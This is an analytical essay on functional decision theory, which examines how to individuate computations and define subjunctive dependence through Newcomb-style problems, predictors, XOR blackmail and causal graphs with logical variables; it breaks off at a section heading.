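Some systems compute several functions even by Chalmers's standard. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, discuss Shagrir's example of a circuit with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4) or high (5–6) voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. To describe the circuit in terms of 0 and 1, we have to group the medium voltages with either the high or the low ones.

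| Inputs | Output | Medium counts as 1 | Medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column the circuit computes "or", since it returns 1 when at least one input is 1. In the last column it computes "and". Both descriptions hold for every input, so Chalmers's condition rules out neither.

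The labels are a second source of ambiguity. If medium voltage is grouped with low, the circuit computes "and" when high voltage stands for 1 and "or" when it stands for 0. MacAskill's calculators are ambiguous in this way. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini considers relabelling harmless because it doesn't change how a system works, and he thinks the real problem is how to group physical states. Fresco and colleagues point out that settling the grouping doesn't determine the labels.

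Philosophers who favour a semantic solution appeal to what the voltages represent. Fresco and colleagues appeal instead to what the circuit is for within a larger system. Connecting the circuit to a robot arm does not by itself settle which function it computes, because there is also more than one way to group the arm's movements.

In a decision problem, the way a payoff is triggered can determine which description of the circuit predicts it. Suppose that the circuit's output controls a mechanism that puts $1,000,000 in a box. If 3 volts are enough to trigger it, the "or" description correctly predicts when the box will be full. If it takes 5 volts, the "and" description does. The threshold is a physical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so an agent could know exactly when she would be paid. But she still wouldn't know which function's output to imagine being different.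 If her twin had an identical circuit, any grouping applied to both would give them the same function. But a predictor's hardware may be nothing like the agent's brain, and then there is no single grouping to apply to both.

### How much of a function must two systems share?

Suppose we know which functions two systems compute, and that the functions are almost the same. An agent considers two yes-or-no facts about her situation and cooperates if at least one of them holds. Her partner cooperates if exactly one holds. A third participant always cooperates. Writing 1 for "yes" and for "cooperate", they behave as follows:

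| Facts | Agent ("at least one") | Partner ("exactly one") | Third participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent and her partner agree on three inputs out of four. If dependence requires them to share the whole function, the partner's choice never depends on the agent's function, even on the three inputs where they agree. That requirement is too strict, because any two people will differ over some question they will never be asked.

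Agreement on the one input the two systems actually receive is not enough for dependence, because it could be a coincidence. With two possible acts, half of all possible functions give the same output as the agent's on any one input.

An intermediate proposal is to restrict both functions to the three inputs on which they agree, so that the partner computes the agent's function on this smaller set. But the third participant also agrees with the agent on three inputs, and he would cooperate whatever the facts were. Once we know the outputs of two functions, we can always pick out the inputs on which they agree, so counting agreements will not distinguish dependence from luck.

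The partner's internal steps are more informative. Suppose she first works out whether at least one fact holds, then whether both do, and cooperates if the first answer is yes and the second is no. In that case, one of her stages computes the agent's function. We can reverse the result of that stage directly and see whether her choice changes.

| Facts | Result of the "at least one" stage | Partner's choice | Her choice with that stage reversed |
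|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Her choice depends on the shared stage for the three inputs on which she agrees with the agent, but not for the fourth, so dependence can vary with the input. But she could have made the same choices for all four inputs by checking whether the first fact holds without the second, and then whether the second holds without the first. No stage would then compute the agent's function. Whether she and the agent share a subfunction therefore depends on her algorithm as well as her function.

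Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a neural network that departs from an intended computation on one input. They say that, strictly speaking, the network implements a different computation that includes the exception. They add that the intended computation may still explain the network better, for instance if a larger system treats the exceptional answer as an error and tends to correct it. By a similar standard, we might say that a near-twin computes the agent's function and sometimes gets it wrong, but we would then have to explain what makes one of the twin's answers a mistake.

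### Functions, algorithms and programs

Requiring two systems to share a program, or even an algorithm, would be too strict, because it would exclude calculators that add by different methods. One defender of FDT makes the same point about sorting. Quicksort and counting sort are different algorithms, but they put a given list in the same order.

In mathematics, a function is just a set of pairs of inputs and outputs, so a function that took 6288 and 1048 to 7000 would not be addition. This is a drawback when an agent needs to suppose that "this function" returned something else, because the agent must then identify the function by something other than its pairs, such as the description "the function that this procedure computes".

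Two circuits described by Geiger and colleagues show that systems can compute the same function in different ways. Each circuit takes four inputs and outputs whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The first circuit compares the inputs within each pair and then compares the two results. The second also compares the first pair, but it computes its answer directly from all four inputs and never uses that comparison. Reversing the result for the first pair therefore changes the first circuit's answer but not the second's. A device that only compared first pairs would share a part with both circuits, but that part affects the answer only in the first.

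That may suggest going back to algorithms, but it is harder to say which algorithm a system implements than which function it computes. Under a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, a neural network that gives the right outputs for a task implements every algorithm for that task if it is large enough, it meets some other mild conditions, and we put no limits on the mapping. The theorem makes the network's algorithm ambiguous, but not its function. It also weakens the test of reversing a stage by hand, because a sufficiently contrived mapping can locate almost any stage in the network.

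These mappings are very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues could not find them in practice, even with neural networks trained for the purpose. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this fact always explains anything. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do with new inputs, and simpler mappings are more likely to do that. This is also a sensible reason for an agent to prefer simpler mappings, though it makes the choice of mapping depend partly on what she wants to predict.

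### From output to act

Even when we know the agent's decision function, its output still has to cause her act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) simplifies this step by treating the function as the only cause of the act. This makes the smoking lesion problem harder to describe, because the lesion is supposed to cause smoking. If only the function can cause smoking, the lesion has to work by changing the function's inputs, such as the agent's cravings, or by giving her a different function.

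A real agent's hand can also slip and do something other than what her function returns. Suppose it does the opposite 10% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, the value of each output then depends on whether an infallible predictor forecasts the output or the movement of the hand.

| The function returns | Predictor forecasts the output | Predictor forecasts the movement |
|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | $1,000,100 | $900,100 |
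| two-boxing | $900 | $100,900 |

In the middle column, as in the case of the muscle spasm, a slip leaves the million in place, and the agent whose function returns one-boxing gains an extra $1,000 whenever her hand takes both boxes. In the last column, one-boxing is better by $799,200, compared with $999,000 if her hand never slipped. If it slipped half the time, the advantage would disappear. The prediction can therefore depend strongly or weakly on the same function, depending on which event the predictor forecasts.

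This calculation assumes that the slip happens after the function has returned its answer. A fault inside the brain is harder to classify. We could say that the brain failed to compute the agent's function on that occasion, or that it computed a function that includes the fault. On the second view, the agent never makes a mistake. The first view requires a standard for working correctly. A calculator's designer can provide that standard, but nobody designed the agent.

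### The person and the algorithm

Soares avoids some of this difficulty by distinguishing a person from the algorithm that makes her decisions. In an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he denied that he personally controls the past in Newcomb's problem. He argued that the box is full because a simple algorithm one-boxes, and that he is a much longer calculation containing that algorithm. He compared this to two calculators, one of which checks whether 7 divides 1331, and somebody bets on the result. The other checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes testing whether 7 divides it. He said it would be odd to call the longer calculation the cause of the bet.

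The distinction explains why a predictor can foresee that someone will one-box but not what she would draw on a sheet of paper. It also means two people can depend on the same algorithm without either controlling the other. Carlsmith asked whether Soares controls the algorithm's output. Soares replied that the algorithm controls him, but granted that it is also part of him. Carlsmith suspected that they would soon be arguing only about terminology.

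Part of the disagreement is verbal, but the size of the algorithm matters. Soares thinks that someone who is still wavering over Newcomb's problem brings much more of her personality to the choice than he does. If so, fewer things share her algorithm, and a simple model is less likely to predict her. Soares also holds that anyone who thinks she can override her decision algorithm has misidentified it. That makes it true by definition that the algorithm determines the choice, but does not show that the algorithm is small enough for anyone else to share.

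### What would have moved her?

When an agent imagines choosing differently, she may have to imagine a reason for it. Schwarz, in *Why would you do that?* (2019), raises this as a problem for CDT. Suppose someone afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone to the edge, perhaps she would not have been afraid. Going might then seem the better choice, since she would enjoy the view without fear, but she can't choose to lose her fear. Or perhaps she would still have been afraid, and a glitch in her brain would have made her go. She would then probably have turned round at once and seen a doctor, which isn't what we want to consider when we ask whether she should go. Schwarz argues that mixing the two possibilities only combines their problems.

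A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that whenever we imagine another choice, we might presuppose that the agent's desires stay the same, and that she has some reason for her act that keeps moving her until she finishes it. Schwarz replied that she may have no reason to go to the edge. She would then presumably notice that she was doing something bizarre.

Neither of Schwarz's possibilities lets FDT recommend both smoking and one-boxing. If refraining from smoking meant that the agent lacked the craving, she would probably also lack the lesion, and refraining would look better. If one-boxing meant that her brain had glitched, a predictor who had modelled her normal reasoning would not have foreseen it, and two-boxing would look better. FDT could recommend both smoking and one-boxing only if she kept the same desires and reasoned without a glitch, yet reached a different conclusion. That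 is impossible if the function and its input are both fixed.

FDT also has to deal with what happens a moment later. Suppose her function had returned "walk to the edge". One second later it receives almost the same input. If it then returns its usual answer, she turns round, as in Schwarz's example. If it returns "walk" again, we have changed its output for more than one input, and we need a rule for which outputs change together.

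## Dependence through simulation and prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a forecast can depend on a choice even when the predictor does not compute the agent's decision function. This suggests defining dependence by the forecast rather than by what the predictor's brain computes. A forecast depends on a decision function if the forecast would have been different had the function returned a different output for the input the agent receives. How the predictor made the forecast determines whether it meets this condition.

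### How predictors work

The easiest predictor to assess runs an exact copy of the agent's decision procedure. If the copy and the agent receive the same input, they return the same output, so a different output from the procedure would have led to a different prediction.

The Bomb case in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* shows why the input matters. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Right. The predictor left a note explaining that the forecast was Right. According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left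 too and there would be no bomb. He objects that an agent who follows this advice burns to death.

A commenter asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the forecast depends on what the function returns when Left is empty, and a real agent who sees a bomb can take Right without implying anything about the forecast. The forecast depends on the real agent's present choice only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In that case, an agent who always takes Left saves $100 nearly every time and burns to death once in a trillion trillion. That policy is better on average unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, though MacAskill thinks averages are irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb.

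A predictor can also reason about a procedure without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor foresees that a CDT agent will two-box because she can follow the agent's reasoning. A programmer might likewise prove from a program's text that it will return "one-box". A valid proof could not have reached that conclusion if the program had returned something else, so the forecast seems to depend on the output. But the proof starts from the program's text, and if we hold that text fixed while supposing a different output, it is unclear which step would have failed. One sceptic about FDT adds that searching for a proof about a program is a very different computation from running it, so a shared function does not explain the dependence.

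The predictor's model need not be complete. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, proposes a version of FDT that relies only on links an agent can find and test, which can be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer and differ in everything else. Someone who modelled one of them on the other could predict that response accurately, but not most other decisions.

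Other predictors use a record of the agent's past choices. Her decision function produced those choices, so the record would have been different if the function had returned something else on those occasions. It does not follow that the record would have been different if the function returned something else today.

Finally, a predictor may rely on a trait, as Levinstein and Soares's predictor does with eye colour. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a variant in which the predictor tests for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. That test may well be more accurate than the predictor in Newcomb's original problem, but its result would be the same whatever the agent's function returned.

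| Basis of the forecast | Would it differ if the function returned something else now? |
|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Yes, if the simulation receives the agent's input |
| Model or proof | Yes, if the reasoning is right about this decision |
| Past choices | Only if those choices would have been different too |
| Eye colour, nationality or a gene | Usually not |

### Forecasts from traits

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. For example, the predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. Or the predictor might have painted the box with the $1,000 green because green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. A Newcomb problem only requires a predictor that does better than chance. If FDT treats such forecasts as mere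 correlations, it recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing the theory.

A blogger who had never written about Newcomb's problem recently asked three language models what he would do, and all three correctly answered that he would one-box. Two relied on circumstantial evidence, such as the circles he moved in, and the third cited an essay he never wrote. None of these predictions required a model of how he would reason in front of the boxes.

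But some of these cases are probably not Newcomb problems in the sense that makes one-boxing attractive. Suppose an Englishwoman knows that the predictor fills the box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. The box in front of her is empty whatever she does, so even under EDT she should take the $1,000. One-boxing is good news only if she doesn't know which trait she has or which trait the predictor uses. She is then like the smoker who cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and many one-boxers think that person should smoke.

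Demski suggests that defenders of FDT distinguish evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the million, from functional ones, in which the million depends on the function's output. The gene case is only evidential, while Drescher's version with transparent boxes is only functional, because the agent can already see the money. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to rest on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method. This may be true of people's first reaction, since they are usually told only that the predictor is reliable. But they may assume that such a reliable predictor must be following the agent's reasoning, and may change their minds on learning that she looks only at passports.

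Even a forecast based on nationality can depend slightly on the agent's function. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why the agent, who is Scottish, two-boxes. If she one-boxed, those 10% might one-box too. Suppose that 45% of Scots one-box, that none of the fairy-tale readers do, and that the predictor expects each Scot to do what most Scots do. If those readers one-boxed instead, the proportion would rise to 55% and the forecast would change. If only 20% of Scots one-boxed to begin with, the proportion would rise to 30% and the forecast would stay the same. This assumes that the other readers share her reasoning. If they reached the same conclusion by different reasoning, a change in her function's output would not affect their choices.

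### Casper's definition

Under Casper's definition, a predictor subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that she forecasts the agent's acts from correlations that the choice of the agent's source code cannot confound. The definition does not mention what the predictor computes. Suppose a designer writes the agent's program before the predictor starts work. If the designer can break the correlation between the forecast and the act by writing a different program, then the choice of source code can confound that correlation, and it doesn't count.

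Casper tests this on a version of the eye-colour case in which nearly all brown-eyed people one-box and nearly all blue-eyed people two-box. If the designer of a brown-eyed agent writes a program that two-boxes, the predictor will still expect one-boxing, so the agent will receive $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A blue-eyed agent with the same program will receive $1,000 instead of nothing. The two-boxing program is better in both cases, and the prediction does not depend on the program. The designer cannot gain this way against a predictor who simulates the agent, because a two-boxing program would produce a two-boxing simulation.

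Casper says "to the extent" but does not give a scale. One natural measure is how much the designer's choice changes the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing:

P(forecast is one-boxing, if the program one-boxes) − P(forecast is one-boxing, if the program two-boxes).

The predictor's dependence on the program can be measured as the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for a one-boxing program, minus the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for a two-boxing program. This difference is 0 for the predictor who uses eye colour and 1 for a perfect simulator. For a predictor who forecasts either program correctly 99% of the time, it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With Newcomb's usual prizes, a one-boxing program earns more on average than a two-boxing program when the difference exceeds 0.001. Lewis and Sjölander derived the same threshold in other ways.

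The measure also suggests how to test a predictor. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends randomised trials to learn whether a successful predictor is following people's reasoning or just reading a gene. The experimenter would have to randomly change how people reason before the predictor examines them, and then see whether the forecasts changed too. This would be easy with computer programs. Telling people at the last minute which boxes to take would not be enough, since that would make a simulator fail as well.

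Casper thought his definition covered a case that Yudkowsky and Soares's missed, in which a predictor watches an agent's behaviour and guesses at her source code without knowing what function she computes. A critic replied that the agent's decision procedure produced the behaviour, so the original definition already applies, though less directly. Casper largely accepted this and said he had probably been criticising something closer to MacAskill's version, which requires the predictor to run or represent the agent's algorithm.

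The critic also objected that subjunctive dependence isn't always about prediction. Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 don't forecast each other's output, and a psychological twin need not forecast anything either. Extending Casper's definition to any event that the choice of source code would affect would include too much. Suppose someone reads programs and rewards only those that pick the first option in alphabetical order because it comes first. The designer's choice of program would determine the reward even if every program she considered performed the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair because they reward a way of deciding instead of a decision. Casper's restriction to forecasts of acts excludes these problems, but it also excludes the calculators.

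A causal decision theorist can accept everything Casper says about the designer, because the designer's program is a cause of the forecast, as is the early contract to one-box. Casper welcomes this, since he regards the relation as an ordinary common cause.

### Settling an output without choosing a program

One objection is that people don't choose their source code. A reader who liked Casper's definition pointed out that FDT is also meant for humans. Another saw a regress, in which an agent chooses her source code by running earlier source code, which she must have chosen by running still earlier code. Casper answered that people can adopt new habits and ways of thinking. That helps someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem next year, but not someone already facing the boxes.

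Another reply in the same discussion was that an agent never selects her algorithm. The algorithm is fixed, and she settles what it returns by running it. The commenter gave an example in which the agent is offered $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now, while someone else offers her $1,000 to keep it down. By raising her hand, she determines that the earlier state implied she would, without changing that state or her algorithm. On this view she should raise her hand, whereas a follower of CDT would keep it down and take the $1,000.

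A sceptic objected that this is true of any choice. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, her program must have been one that takes it, and an evidential decision theorist can say so too. The reply therefore explains how an agent can deliberate without choosing her program, but not why she should treat a forecast as depending on her output and a gene as independent of it.

We could adapt Casper's definition by replacing the designer's choice of program with the agent's choice of output. The definition would then apply to people, but it would be much less clear. A designer can install either program, and we can observe what the predictor does in each case. But a fixed program has only one output on a fixed input, so we would have to suppose something impossible to ask what would follow from a different output. Casper's definition gives clear answers because it avoids this supposition,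 which FDT requires once the agent is facing the boxes.

The two versions also differ in how much they change. Programs that give different answers to Newcomb's problem may behave differently in many other situations, including many the agent has already faced. Changing the output on one input need not change behavior in any of those situations. This difference matters most when the predictor relies on the agent's past choices.

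### The record of 100 games

Casper's critic describes a predictor who has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times and expects her to one-box in the next game if and only if she one-boxed in more than half of those games. The critic argues that the forecast depends on the agent's function because the same function produced her earlier choices. If the function returns one-boxing, she one-boxed every time, so the box is full and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns two-boxing, she always two-boxed and gets $1,000.

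Casper disagreed. He imagined having one-boxed 100 times and now being free to change his strategy. The predictor would still expect him to one-box because of his record, so he could take both boxes and receive $1,001,000. The critic answered that either Casper's source code has changed or his strategy takes the earlier games into account, and that in both cases there is no full dependence under anyone's definition.

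The disagreement disappears once we specify the function's input. If the agent cannot tell the games apart, the function receives the same input 101 times and must return the same act each time. If the input includes the game number, the function can return one-boxing for games 1 to 100 and two-boxing for game 101. The following table shows what she receives in game 101.

| | Function returns one-boxing for game 101 | Function returns two-boxing for game 101 |
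|---|---|---|
| All games give the same input | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The number is part of the input, and she one-boxed in games 1 to 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second row, the forecast depends on the earlier outputs and not on the present one. It might not depend on any single earlier output. If she had two-boxed only in game 50, the record would have contained 99 one-boxing games, and the predictor would have made the same forecast. But if she had one-boxed exactly 51 times, a change in any one of those games would have reduced the count to 50, which is not more than half.

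Real people usually remember whether they have played before, which seems to put them in the second row. But an agent might notice the number of the game, dismiss it as irrelevant, and consider only the boxes and the prizes. The stage that makes the decision would then receive the same input in every game, even though her brain as a whole would not. If we suppose that this stage returned something else, all 101 choices change, but if we suppose that only her final answer in game 101 was different, the record stays the same. So the verdict depends on which stage counts as her decision function, as well as on what she remembers.

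The critic also reports a way to exploit this predictor, which he learned from Soares. If the agent will face only predictors of this kind, she can one-box in slightly more than half of the games and two-box in the rest. The predictor will always expect one-boxing and always fill the box. The agent receives $1,000,000 when she one-boxes and $1,001,000 when she two-boxes. If she two-boxes in a proportion *q* of the games, her average is

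$1,000,000 + *q* × $1,000,

which approaches $1,000,500 as *q* approaches one half. The critic's figure is therefore right as a limit if the predictor counts all earlier games. If she counts only the latest 100, the agent can two-box in at most 49 games out of any 100, for an average of $1,000,490.

To carry out this plan, the agent has to know the number of the game or her record so far, so her function returns different acts for different inputs. The forecast in each game depends causally on what she did in earlier games, not on what she does in that one. A follower of CDT who looked ahead would therefore have the same reason to one-box in many of the early games, since each time she would give up $1,000 to protect later millions. She would two-box in a game she knew was the last, and so would a follower of FDT whose function took the number of the game as an input. The exploit is good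 advice for repeated games, but it is not evidence for a kind of dependence that CDT ignores.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a similar exploit against a simulator. An agent who can detect whether she is inside the simulation should one-box if she is and two-box if she isn't. The forecast then depends on her function's output for the simulated situation, not for the real one, so she gets $1,001,000.

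### Sudden changes in the advice

MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp distinction where none exists. He imagines a physical process *S*, similar to the lesion, that causes people to one-box and also causes the money to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that *S* affects the money through another agent, who sees that *S* will make someone one-box and therefore fills the box. FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing, though MacAskill thinks it should not matter whether the influence of *S* passes through an agent. In another version, *S* gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

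Some defenders of FDT reply that it makes no difference whether an agent is involved. If a person fills the box whenever a scan shows the lesion-like process, she is reading a trait, and the right advice is still to two-box. This seems correct, but MacAskill's description leaves open how she gets from *S* to a forecast. If *S* contains a full specification of the decision procedure and she works out what that procedure will return, she is simulating the decision-maker. Had the procedure returned something else, *S* would have been the same, but her calculation would have come out differently. How she uses *S* therefore determines whether her forecast depends on the procedure's output, regardless of whether she is an agent.

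Other replies point out that any theory that tells people to choose the best option will sometimes change its advice abruptly. If the price of one hotel slowly rises, at some point a traveller will switch to another. As the risk of a fire grows, at some point it becomes worth buying insurance. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example for FDT itself. A blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, and the blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent who would refuse faces blackmail only when the predictor makes a mistake. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and FDT recommends it. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second rate as 0.011%, at which refusing would cost only $110.)

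The same kind of switch appears in Newcomb's problem if dependence comes in degrees. As an illustration, suppose that the predictor simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise goes by a fixed trait. Let *t* be the probability that the trait leads her to expect one-boxing. For an agent who counts the simulation as depending on her function and the trait as independent of it, the expected values are:

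- one-boxing: [*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*] × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *s*)*t* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing *t* cancel when we subtract, so one-boxing is better by *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. It is the better choice exactly when *s* exceeds 0.001, regardless of *t*.

| Probability of simulation | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.002 | $1,000 |
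| 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The advice switches at 0.001, but the advantage of one-boxing changes smoothly, so near that point it hardly matters what the agent does. This answers the complaint that a small change in the situation should not reverse the advice.

The probability *s* can also represent the agent's confidence that the predictor follows her reasoning. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* has its agent weigh each link by the probability that it is real, and otherwise reason as CDT does. The post nevertheless says that she should usually two-box against a shrewd person who relies on gut instinct, because such a person's insight is limited. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.001. With Newcomb's usual prizes, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the person's guess would have been the same whatever her function returned. She might reasonably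 be that sure if the person judged her by her clothes or accent, but hardly if he knew her well.

MacAskill can respond that his example involves a change in the makeup of *S*, not in a probability. If one tiny alteration makes *S* compute the agent's function, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. The hotel example has no such jump, because the hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. An agent who was unsure where the boundary lay might gradually become more confident that she had passed it, and the advice she received would then switch when the options were nearly tied. But only her estimate of the dependence would change gradually, and an agent who knew every physical detail and where the boundary lay would still face the jump.

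Demski notes that a tiny physical difference can also change a problem's causal structure, and CDT's advice along with it. Pressing a button could be worth $1,000,000 if a wire touches a terminal, and nothing if the wire stops just short. Nobody finds this implausible, because we know what it takes for a current to flow and can check whether it does. There is no comparable agreement about what it takes for *S* to compute the agent's function. MacAskill's example is therefore a better argument against FDT's account of computation than against sudden changes in its advice.

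## Dependence as an intervention on a logical variable in a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares also define dependence formally, without requiring an account of computation. The agent's model of the world includes a variable for the output of her decision function, and a graph specifies how changing one variable affects the others. A fact depends on the output if it changes when she sets that variable directly. Unlike an ordinary variable, which stands for an event, this logical variable stands for a mathematical fact. Her model might also have a logical variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.

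### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operation more general than setting a variable, which they wrote as true(φ). It would take any logical sentence φ and change the agent's probability distribution P to represent a scenario in which φ holds. In their example, P(Riemann | true(not twin primes)) would be the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. An FDT agent with observations *x* would then choose the act *a* with the highest value of E(V | true(FDT(P, *x*) = *a*)).

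They gave this operator up because they did not know how to define it. Instead they let the agent's graph G cover logical and mathematical structure as well as causes, and they reused Pearl's do operator. Write O for the variable that stands for the output of FDT on the inputs P, G and *x*. The definition becomes

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest value of E(V | do(O = *a*)).

This formula differs from CDT's in two ways. First, the agent sets O instead of her act. Second, her observation *x* determines which variable she sets, because *x* is an input to her function and each input has its own output variable. A CDT agent would condition on *x* instead.

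The formula seems circular, since O belongs to the model and O's full name mentions the model. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this circularity is harmless. The agent needs a variable for her output but doesn't need to know its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself. Programmers call this quining. A program that prints its own text consists of a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template, so it doesn't need endless nested copies.

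An agent may also be certain what she will do, and so give every other output probability zero. Conditioning on one of those outputs is undefined, whereas do(O = *a*) overwrites the old value. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of their colleagues hope for an evidential version of FDT that conditions on logical facts, but nobody has defined conditional probabilities for logical sentences that are false. The do operator avoids that difficulty only because the graph already specifies what else would change.

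### Newcomb's problem on the graph

For Newcomb's problem the model needs a variable for whether the predictor is accurate this time, which has probability 0.99. The equations are:

- Act := O
- Prediction := O if the predictor is accurate, and the other option if not
- Box := full if Prediction is one-boxing, and empty if not
- V := the money in whatever Act takes

Setting O to one-boxing makes the box full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. Setting O to two-boxing makes the box full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they come from an intervention on O.

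An agent who follows this reasoning can foresee that she will one-box, so she is already 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to take both boxes, because supposing that she takes both requires supposing that her function returned something else, and on her graph that changes the prediction too.

The smoking lesion needs a different graph, with no path from the output to cancer. It also needs two logical variables, because the lesion affects what the agent wants and her wants are among the function's inputs. One variable is the output of an agent who values smoking at $1,000, and the other is the output of one who values it at −$1. The lesion determines which variable controls the act, and she can't tell which agent she is. If she does like smoking and gives the lesion probability *p*, setting the first variable to "smoke" gains her $1,000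 only if that variable controls her act, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000.

This calculation changes one output and holds the other fixed, although both come from the same algorithm given nearly the same input. If the two outputs changed together, smoking would be better by the full $1,000. The advice is the same either way, but omitting an arrow between the outputs assumes that they don't change together, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue for that assumption.

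### The termite letter

XOR blackmail is the problem this method handles best. The agent receives the letter if and only if her house is sound and she would pay, or it has termites and she would refuse. Let O now be the output of her function when she reads the letter. The graph has arrows from O and from the termites to the letter, but none from O to the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify the probability of termites. If it is 1%, the cases are as follows.

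| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O is "pay" | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| O is "refuse" | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Setting O changes the column in which a letter arrives but does not change the 1% and 99% probabilities, so refusing saves $990 on average. An EDT agent would pay, so it gets the letter 99% of the time.

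*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tells the original story, which is about a program that trades shares. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who can predict the program asks for $100 million on similar terms. On the same kind of graph, refusing has an expected loss of $600,000 and paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million.

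The graph for a CDT agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is simpler. The infestation influences the predictor, the predictor influences the act, and the infestation and the act determine the payoff. On that graph, someone who knows that the letter came should learn nothing about termites from the act, because the infestation affects the act only through the letter. Yet in the story, if the agent pays on reading the letter, the house must have no termites. The graph is missing a variable that influences both the letter and the act, and O is that variable. Yudkowsky added a variable for 678 × 987 for the same reason, to explain why two distant screens match. This is a good argument for adding a variable, but it doesn't show that the variable has to be logical. A variable for the physical state of the agent's brain before the forecast would explain the correlation just as well.

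### What a graph has to satisfy

The logicians Barbero and Yang (2022), in *Characterizing counterfactuals and dependencies over (generalized) causal teams*, give an example in which an intervention destroys a dependence. It has a variable U that is 0 or 1 and three equations:

- X := U
- Y := X + 1
- Z := 2Y + X + U

| | X | Y | Z | Y after setting X to 1 | Z after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
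| U = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Before the intervention, anyone who knows Y can work out Z. After it, Y is 2 in both rows, but Z is 5 in one and 6 in the other. A dependence found in a record of cases may therefore vanish when a variable is set by hand, so the record cannot replace the equations.

An intervention makes sense only if each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that the others still hold when we delete one. The graph must also have no cycles, or there might be no order in which to recompute the variables. Barbero and Yang consider only graphs without cycles, partly because some philosophers think that graphs with cycles have no causal interpretation.

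The random influences on different variables must also be independent. If they are not, the graph is missing a common cause, as the simple termite graph was. If they are, the probability of any complete set of values is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Statisticians can test a causal graph by checking data for the independences that this rule implies.

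### Why logical variables strain these conditions

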